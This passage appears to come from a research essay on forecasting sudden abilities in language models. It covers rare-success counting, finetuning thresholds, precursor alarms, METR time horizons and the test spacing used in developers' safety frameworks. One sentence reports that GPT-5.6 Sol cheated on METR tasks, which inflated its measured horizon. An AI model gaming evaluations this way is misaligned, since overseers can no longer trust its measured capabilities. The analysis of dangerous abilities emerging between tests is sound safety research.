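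| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one line | Forecast from separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (first series) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming (second series) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The forecasts are good, and other researchers had cited the film task as an example of a sudden jump. This supports the scoring explanation, since the flat part of the curve came from a test too coarse to detect progress. But even the largest model succeeded less than 6% of the time on each task, so the experiment covers only the beginning of the rise. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next one and, since the training text grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much computing power.

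PassUntil doesn't work well for multiple-choice tests because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which hides any small improvement. The method also needs a quick way to check answers, since a hard problem may take 100,000 attempts.

### When improvement speeds up

On some tasks, the line bends. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks that require picking up a deliberately unusual pattern from worked examples. On five of them, the success rate pulled further and further ahead of the formula, so a line through the smaller models would have underestimated the success rate of the larger ones. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. They call the bending "accelerated emergence" and say it remains hard to predict. They fitted curves to these results afterward and did not forecast them.

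A long chain of steps might seem the obvious cause, but their mathematics rules out the simplest version of it. If a task has several independent steps and the success rate of each follows the formula, then

$$-\ln p = \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}.$$

The steps that improve quickly soon stop causing failures, and the step that improves most slowly then limits overall progress. The line bends the other way, and progress becomes slower than the formula predicts.

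They suggest that a model may instead have two ways of solving the same problem. Suppose that the model uses whichever works better, and that −ln *p* is 5*N*^−0.1 for a rule of thumb and 20*N*^−0.5 for a general procedure, where *N* is now the model's size relative to the smallest model. Up to *N* = 32, the rule of thumb works better, and success rises from 0.7% to 2.9%. Extending that trend to *N* = 1,000 gives 8%, but by then the general procedure succeeds 53% of the time. This would be a jump without organized complexity, because neither method depends on the other.

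A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the five tasks better than the straight line did. This is weak evidence, because the curve also has more adjustable constants and nobody looked inside the models for the two mechanisms. If the idea is right, it limits all forecasts from early successes, because a forecaster can precisely measure the method a model uses now without learning about the one that will replace it.

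### Moving the jump to smaller models

Finer measurement may not help on multiple-choice tests. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that on MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, even the probability of the right answer stays flat before it rises. They therefore *finetuned* small models, training them further on examples of the task. A finetuned model begins to beat guessing at a higher loss, and so earlier in scaling, than a model that sees only a few worked examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier the jump comes.

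To turn this into a forecast, they finetuned many saved copies of a small model on different amounts of data and fitted

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Here *L* is the model's loss before finetuning, *D* is the number of finetuning examples, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and *B* is the score from guessing. The other letters are constants. The first formula is a simple version of Du and colleagues' threshold. The second describes how finetuning moves that threshold. One can estimate the threshold with almost no finetuning by setting *D* to the handful of examples in a prompt.

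Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, and used the larger models to find the true thresholds. The forecasts were all within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out later copies of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. The ratio in computing power was 4.3 for MMLU, 3.9 for school math problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

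A small error in predicted loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the score would start to rise at a loss 0.15 lower. According to LLaMA 2's scaling law, reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the required size by a factor of two or more. For smaller models, the same difference in loss takes a smaller increase in size. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check this forecast.

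The method can also compare training texts, for which average loss is a poor measure. A second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on different text, and its MMLU scores began to rise at a higher loss than the first version's, with both losses measured on the same web pages. Snell and colleagues used only the 3-billion-parameter models to predict, correctly, which version would improve first.

Nobody knows why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use. Snell and colleagues warn that this forecasting method may work less well when a task combines many different skills, as AI agents' tasks do. A few hundred examples may be enough to supply one missing skill but not several that depend on one another, so the method could be weakest where organized complexity matters most.

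### Splitting a benchmark by difficulty

A flat score can also hide improvement on some questions and decline on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As models grew, results on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again, while results on the hardest questions got worse before they improved. Early on, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed roughly flat. It began to climb at about the point where results on the easiest questions started to improve again. The same pattern appeared, to varying degrees, on five other benchmarks.

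One of the hardest questions is which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to answer as if the "doesn't" were missing. On average they gave a probability of 0.29 to the option that would then be right and only 0.18 to the correct one. A slightly better model may give that wrong option an even higher probability, and only a much better one will take the negation into account.

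Changes in the models' confidence, rather than their knowledge, may explain part of the pattern. Wu and Lo measured error as the squared difference between 1 and the probability a model gave the right option. A model that is certain of its guesses has an error of 0 on the questions it happens to get right and 1 on the others. If it instead gives each of four options 25%, its error is 0.56 on every question. Its error has then risen on the "easy" questions and fallen on the "hard" ones, although it has learned nothing. The smaller models performed close to chance overall, so some of the easy questions may be ones they guessed correctly by luck.

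Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below the jump, they fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the coming rise on MMLU, which an ordinary S-shaped curve missed, and it also did better than that curve on arithmetic.

However, they chose the type of each curve after seeing the trends, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice. For the hard questions they used a parabola, which keeps rising once it has turned upward. They also identified the threshold by eye from the full results. A forecaster with only small models would have neither advantage, so the method still needs a test on a benchmark where nobody has yet seen the jump.

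*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses difficulty differently. Averaging results over very different questions produces a curve that a simple formula cannot fit. For example, if a model's loss on the right answer is 0 for one question and 4.6 for another, it answers the first correctly every time and the second 1% of the time, averaging about 50%. But the average loss of 2.3 would suggest a success rate of only 10%.

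They trained nine models at ByteDance, from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, and forecast the largest model's scores on eight benchmarks from the other eight models:

1. Each smaller model answers every question 100 times. The success rates, listed in order of model size, describe how the question gets easier with scale.
2. A program groups questions with similar lists.
3. For each group, the researchers fit a curve of accuracy against computing power. They set aside the groups in which the small models show no steady improvement.
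4. They extend the remaining curves to the large model, and use existing models to convert the score on those questions into a score on the whole benchmark.

The new method's predictions were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and 2.68 at most. The usual method, which predicts scores from average loss, was off by 5.29 points on average and 9.39 at most. The new method was less accurate on a model with a different design, where it was off by 3.11 points on average and 8.11 at most.

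Xu and colleagues present the method as a way to handle sudden abilities, but its third step sets aside the questions on which an ability is most likely to appear suddenly. On one benchmark of reasoning tasks, only 53% of the questions remained. The fourth step accounts for the excluded questions by assuming that performance on them is related to performance on the predictable ones in the same way as in an earlier model, such as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. This works for a developer who is catching up with existing models, but it helps little with an ability that no model has, because no earlier model can supply that relationship.

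The finetuning method relies on the rule that models with equal loss have equal ability, but the same experiments also showed exceptions to it. On one exam-style benchmark, smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones at the same training loss. On school math, the score at a given loss depended on how the researchers reduced the learning rate during training.

### Curves with room for a break

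Another approach is to keep the average score and fit a more flexible curve to it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly together. With one break, the curve is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left[1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right]^{-c_1 f},$$

where *y* is an error rate or loss and *x* is the quantity being scaled, such as model size or training data. Well below *d* the term in brackets is close to 1, and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent *c*₀. Well above *d* the exponent is *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f* determines how sharp the change is.

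Such a curve can describe a jump and often extrapolates well. On a standard set of 20 language tasks, it was the most accurate of five forecasting formulas in 75% of cases, although half of those tasks measured loss rather than ability. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, its error averaged 5.17 points and reached 13.05 at worst, the largest error of any method they tried.

Predicting a break from points before it is much harder, because a sharp break barely changes the curve beforehand. If *c*₁ is 2 and *f* is 0.1, which makes the break sharp, the bracketed term changes the curve by only 0.02% at half the scale of the break. A forecaster would need almost perfect measurements to notice it. With a gradual break, where *f* = 1, the same term lowers the curve by more than half at that scale.

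Caballero and colleagues tested this limit on four-digit addition. They trained small networks on different numbers of examples, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each number to remove nearly all the random noise. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only if they included networks trained on at least 720 examples, well after the jump had begun.

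An honest forecast might at least include the possibility of a break. A Bayesian method does this in principle by considering many possible curves and reporting a range. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on artificial scaling curves to produce such ranges. They point out that a flat curve may mean that improvement has finished or that it has not started.

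But when the observed part of a curve is already falling, their training examples never include a new break further on. They decided that almost anything could happen after such a break, and that allowing for it would make the ranges too wide and the forecasts worse. This is reasonable if the aim is a low average error. But the reported range then leaves out the possibility of a new break, so a narrow range is not evidence against a jump.

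*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents a network that predicts the rest of a training run from its first fifth without using a formula. Michael Hu and colleagues trained it on 9,504 score histories from 144 training runs. Each forecast includes a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 77.6% of the time. The network also worked on 13 benchmarks that were not in its training data and on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned only from models of up to 1 billion.

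These forecasts cover a fivefold increase in computing power, but within a single run and mostly on benchmarks where models improve gradually. The network might learn to recognize the early signs of a jump if its training data contained enough examples. Nobody has measured how often it predicts jumps. Its average error could be low even if it missed them, because jumps are rare among benchmark scores.

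### A warning from inside the network

All of these methods measure only the model's outputs. Researchers who know how an ability works can instead look inside the model for a *precursor*, a measurable change that comes before the ability and is needed for it. Howe (2026) did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* for induction, in which a copying head depends on information that a previous-word head adds to each word.

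Howe trained 30 two-layer networks, identical except for their random seeds, on an invented language in which sequences sometimes repeat. The forecasting rule triggered an alarm when a head in the first layer began to attend clearly to the previous word. A network counted as having the ability when it predicted repeated text much better than new text in two tests in a row.

All 30 networks learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm preceded the jump in every run. Networks with earlier alarms also tended to learn induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the jump. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. In at least one run the loss alarm came after the jump, so the rule was mostly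 detecting the jump as it happened.

The networks got slightly better at copying before the jump, but the timing of that early improvement was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the jump (−0.03). Measuring copying ability more finely would therefore not have helped predict when the jump would happen. In this case, at least, a forecaster had to measure part of the mechanism.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new networks. The rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after an alarm. This was right for all 10 runs in a test with wider networks and less repetition in the text, and for 9 of 10 in a test with a different invented language. The precursor narrowed the predicted range to 300 steps, compared with the 1,750-step range in which the first 30 networks all made the jump. Even without the precursor, a fixed guess in the middle of that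 wider range would have been off by at most 875 steps for those networks.

The delay of about 975 steps between the alarm and the jump depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the jump step was a better basis for prediction. In 80 runs with many different settings, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump, so an alarm at step 10,000 implies a jump at around step 11,900. Howe used this ratio to predict a range for the jump in five new runs with another learning rate, and all five jumps fell within the predicted range.

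A ratio of 1.19 gives little warning. If induction appeared on day 60 of a training run at constant speed, the alarm would go off around day 50. That leaves time to pause the run or prepare tests, but it is too late to help decide whether to start the run.

### False alarms

A rule that always raises an alarm will never miss a jump, so a fair test must include runs in which the jump cannot happen. Howe made some of these runs by removing all repetition from the text, and others by using one-layer networks, which cannot form the two-step circuit. The rule raised no false alarms in any of them.

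This was an easy test, because attending to the previous word in that language helped only when the text repeated itself. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous word helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The previous-word head then formed in every run, including ten in which induction was impossible, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten. Ordinary English is more like this second language, because a previous-word head is useful in English even without repetition.

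A combined rule fixed the problem by raising an alarm only when the previous-word head had formed and the network had also begun to get slightly better at copying. It raised no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In ten runs of the second language where induction was possible, the order of the alarms matched the order of the jumps, and the alarm came a median of 1,900 steps before the jump. Neither signal was reliable alone, which makes sense if an ability depends on several parts, because a part that the ability needs can also form for another reason.

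Howe's language networks either all learned induction or could not learn it. Howe's earlier experiments on grokking suggest that jumps are harder to forecast when runs that could learn an ability fail to by chance, like those in Zhao and colleagues' failing group. On modular arithmetic, some failed runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump, and no rule gave a useful warning while keeping false alarms to 5% or less.

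In those experiments, the overall size of the weights was a good predictor of when networks that classified handwritten digits would begin to generalize. When Howe changed the training so that the weights stayed at a fixed size, the networks still learned, but weight size no longer gave a warning. A measure of what the networks had learned about the digits still did. If developers change their training methods, a signal that merely accompanies a jump may fail, and they have a better chance with one that is part of the mechanism.

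Some evidence comes from models that other people trained. In Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another openly available family, the previous-word head formed before induction. The second OLMo generation had the head after 1 billion tokens, when induction was still absent. But all five sets of Pythia models that Howe examined made the jump at about the same point in training, so they can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. Induction is also a simple ability that language models acquire very early.

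### What a forecaster has to know first

The methods differ more in what they require than in how far ahead they reach.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rare successes | Answers that are easy to check, and a few successes by small models | About 2.6 times the computing power |
| Finetuning | Training examples of the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times |
| Grouping by difficulty | Questions on which small models already improve, and a larger model for calibration | A 70-billion-parameter model, from eight smaller ones |
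| Learning from past runs | Scores from the start of the run, and thousands of earlier score histories | 5 times, within one run |
| Precursor | The mechanism behind the ability, and access to the network during training | About 1.2 times, within one run |

Finetuning is the most useful of these for an ability that small models lack completely. It needs no successes and no theory of how the ability works, and it has passed tests on real language models. Precursors give the most precise timing, but they depend on knowing an ability's mechanism, which researchers know for very few abilities. A developer could use finetuning to estimate whether the next model will cross a threshold, then track a precursor during the training run as the model approaches it. Both methods would have to work for the same ability, and so far only induction has a tested precursor.

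None of the methods in the table could warn of an ability that nobody has thought to test, because each one starts with someone naming the ability. PassUntil needs problems that test it, finetuning needs examples of the task, and even the network trained on past runs needs scores on a test that somebody wrote. Howe's precursor also requires knowing the mechanism behind the ability.

Howe tried a general alarm, which looked for changes in the overall pattern of a network's internal activity without reference to any particular ability. In a first set of grokking runs, it gave 34,200 steps of warning. But in a confirmation test, it went off on new runs that never made the jump. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

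Kangaslahti and colleagues' method of splitting the loss by direction is perhaps a better starting point. It identified the skill of carrying without anyone specifying that skill. But it finds such changes only after they have happened, and a person still has to examine each group to work out what the model has learned.

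## Forecasts and safety margins for the largest models

People who plan for the largest models want to know both how capable the models will be overall and whether particular abilities will appear, so they extend broad trends and leave a margin for error. The two trends that get the most attention are scores on an index that combines many benchmarks and the length of the tasks AI can complete.

### An index of many benchmarks

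The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires scores on at least four for each model. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value.

In the data for September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Older types of model had improved by about 6 points a year. If the newer trend continued, the record would have been about 168.6 in late November, with a 90% range of 165.0 to 174.7. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two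 places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Pooling benchmark scores makes the trend steadier because benchmarks have different flaws. One may have wrong answers in its key, and another's questions may have leaked into the training text. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that, by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements should give a better estimate than any single one. Pooling dilutes these errors, but it also dilutes a real jump in one ability.

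The S-shaped curves show that a benchmark score can rise steeply while the index rises steadily. Suppose the expected score on a benchmark goes from 10% to 90% as the index rises by 10 points. At 14 points a year, the best models would make that gain in under nine months. A forecaster who has the curve can predict the rise. But on a new benchmark where every model scores near zero, nobody knows at what index value the rise will begin. Forecasts from average loss have the same problem.

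Pooling also gives no protection against a change that affects many benchmarks at once, like the epidemic in the insurance example. Reasoning models were such a change. The first of them to set a record, o1-mini, was still inside the 90% range for the older trend. Three months later, o1 was 3.5 points above it. By June 2026, a forecast that extended the older trend would have been about 19 points too low.

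### The length of a task

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

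Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The last figure exceeded the 16 hours that METR considered the limit of its tasks. METR's new estimates appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated set of tasks includes much longer ones. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

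The horizon is also an average, and success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it succeeds on average about half the time at roughly that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Knowing the horizon is therefore not enough to predict which tasks GPT-5 can do.

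The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Cheating can make a horizon meaningless. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

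Even a real jump in a model's time horizon may reflect only a small gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes much more progress. Part of the suddenness can come from the measurement scale, as it can with exact-match scoring.

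### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the time horizon have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had seemed to be reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was less than a third as long. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been about 50% faster than in the past, without any very large jumps.

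In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March this already seemed much too low, as Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Still, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes less than three months to grow from 24 hours to 40, about a working week, so the central forecast was not far behind.

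A forecast for one narrower ability did much worse. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict how well models would solve problems without writing out their reasoning. They expected a time horizon of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so an ability expected around 2030 may have arrived in 2026. One case proves little, since people write more about surprises than about forecasts that came true. But one would expect this kind of miss if errors partly cancel in a broad measure but not in a narrow one.

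Both broad trends can also fit benchmark results accurately yet mislead about how well models do real work. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of time horizons at 80% reliability with internal figures from two AI companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

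### Two steep rises

The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Import AI (2026) lists the scores from a July update, and Anthropic published the latest score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

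| Model | Date of release | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in the original study | By October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

These scores look more like a fast climb than a jump. A success rate of 2.5% means one success for every 39 failures, and 41.3% means one for every 1.4. If that ratio had improved at a constant rate, the best score in June would have been about 15%, close to Claude Fable 5's 16.1%.

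The all-or-nothing marking also exaggerates how much changed. Suppose a typical project has 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. To raise its success rate from 2.5% to 41.3%, an agent has to reduce its errors from about 7% of steps to under 2%. That is a big improvement for 13 months, but it doesn't require a break in the trend.

Progress may still have come in bursts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 12 days apart, and the second scored almost twice as high. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half the score of Claude Fable 5.2. At the overall trend's pace, closing that gap would take more than three months, so how fast progress appears depends on which models someone includes.

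ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Over those eight months, Epoch AI's trend line rises by only about 10 points.

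This rise could have been a jump. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that Claude Opus 5, released in July, "easily tops" the test, so some of the rise probably came before the autumn. But a model could lead the others with a score of 5% or 50%, and the shape of the curve depends on which score it had.

Neither rise can be used to test a scaling law. In the GPT-3 experiment, OpenAI changed the size of the model and kept almost everything else the same. Between March and November 2026, developers changed their training methods, the tools they gave their agents, and how much reasoning the models did before answering. Such changes can greatly affect scores even when the model stays the same size. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than on the standard setup. To find out how much of either rise came from scale, researchers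 would have to give the same test, with the same tools and reasoning effort, to models of different sizes trained in the same way.

### What safety rules ask for

Some of the rules that regulators and developers have set allow for forecasts that fail. Developers can use the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign it define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

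The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that the tests fail to bring out, and safeguards that people get around, but the code doesn't specify how large it should be. Developers generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months and run lighter tests in between, at points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in six months, so the margin has to be substantial even without sudden jumps.

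The first versions of the developers' frameworks were more specific and measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year called for tests at every fourfold increase and set a sixfold safety margin, so that a model just short of the warning level would still be safe at the next test. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training on a finished model. Its 2025 version relies on an alert threshold, which is meant to show when a dangerous ability might arrive before the next round of tests.

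Newer thresholds can apply to progress as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

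*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the threshold, which is in the middle of it, has been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

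A threshold for overall progress also gives no warning about a particular ability. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a significant jump in cybersecurity and says it meets the Critical threshold of the company's framework. An index of overall progress might barely register such a change.

### A jump between two tests

Suppose a developer tests a model each time training compute quadruples, and the model's success rate at a dangerous task rises from 10% to 90% while compute grows by a factor of 1.7, like the single skills in the earlier example. With constant computing power, a test on day 10 of the training run is followed by one on day 40. If the rise begins just after the day 10 test, the success rate reaches about 90% by day 17, and the developer unknowingly trains a dangerous model for the 23 days until the next test.

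If the climb is equally likely to begin at any point on a logarithmic scale of compute, the chance that no test falls within it is 1 − ln 1.7 / ln *s*, where *s* is the factor by which compute grows from one test to the next.

| Compute between tests | Chance that no test falls within the climb | Tests per hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 0% | 8.7 |
| 2 times | 23% | 6.6 |
| 4 times | 62% | 3.3 |
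| 6 times | 70% | 2.6 |

A safety margin helps only if the test measures something that changes before the ability does. A developer can't set an alarm at, say, one-sixth of the compute at which an ability appears, because nobody knows that amount in advance. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method can give an earlier warning, but most of its forecasts covered less than a fourfold increase in compute. To rely on it for most abilities, a developer would have to test about twice as often.

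### A forecast that allows for jumps

An honest forecast would have three parts. The first is a projected value for the index, with a range, which is easy to check afterward. Epoch AI's trend, for example, gives about 170 for January 1, 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176.

The second part is a probability for each named ability. Snell and colleagues estimated that LLaMA 2's score on hard programming problems would begin to rise somewhere between 250 and 500 billion parameters. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, a planned model with 400 billion parameters has a 68% chance of being large enough. If only 80% of training runs above the threshold succeed, as in Zhao and colleagues' account of random variation, the chance of success falls to 54%.

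Forecasters need to consider how dangerous abilities are connected as well as how likely each one is. Suppose 20 such abilities each have a 10% chance of appearing in the next model, so that two appear on average. If the abilities are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one appears, but several are unlikely to appear together. If all 20 depend on the same missing skill, there is a 90% chance that none appears and a 10% chance that all do. A safety team that could handle two new dangers at once would usually cope in the first case, but in the second it would be overwhelmed if the shared skill appeared. Weaver's distinction between disorganized and organized complexity therefore affects how large a safety margin should be, even when it doesn't change the forecast for any single ability.

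The third part is a reserve for abilities that nobody has named. A developer could base it on how often earlier models brought such surprises. A standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next model will bring a surprise by adding one to the number of past surprises and dividing by the number of past models plus two. The chance is 1 in 7 after five models without a surprise, and 3 in 7 if two of the five brought one. The reserve is only a pattern prediction, in Hayek's sense, but a developer can still prepare for a surprise, for example by releasing the model to a few users first and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

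### False alarms and delay

Wider safety margins require more frequent testing, and METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. As compute grows a hundredfold, testing after every 1.7-fold increase would require about nine evaluations instead of three or four. Automated tests that run during training would take less time, but they are more likely to miss abilities that take effort to bring out.

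Sensitive alarms also go off when nothing is wrong, as Howe's first warning rule did. Suppose a developer runs 100 rounds of tests, and a dangerous jump follows 10 of them. An alarm that catches nine of the jumps and also goes off in a fifth of the other rounds produces 18 false alarms, so two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. If each false alarm stops work for a month, the developer loses a year and a half. Staff may start to ignore the alarm, and less careful competitors may catch up during the pauses.

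With these figures, the alarm is still worthwhile if catching a jump prevents more than twice as much harm as a needless pause causes. If only one round in 100 precedes a jump, catching it has to prevent about 22 times as much harm as a needless pause causes. Most abilities clearly don't meet that threshold. For example, a model that suddenly gets better at naming films from emojis harms nobody. For an ability such as breaking into computer networks, 22 months of delay could do less harm than one missed jump. The case for wide margins is therefore strongest for a few dangerous abilities, and it depends on how often jumps occur, which nobody has measured for the largest models.
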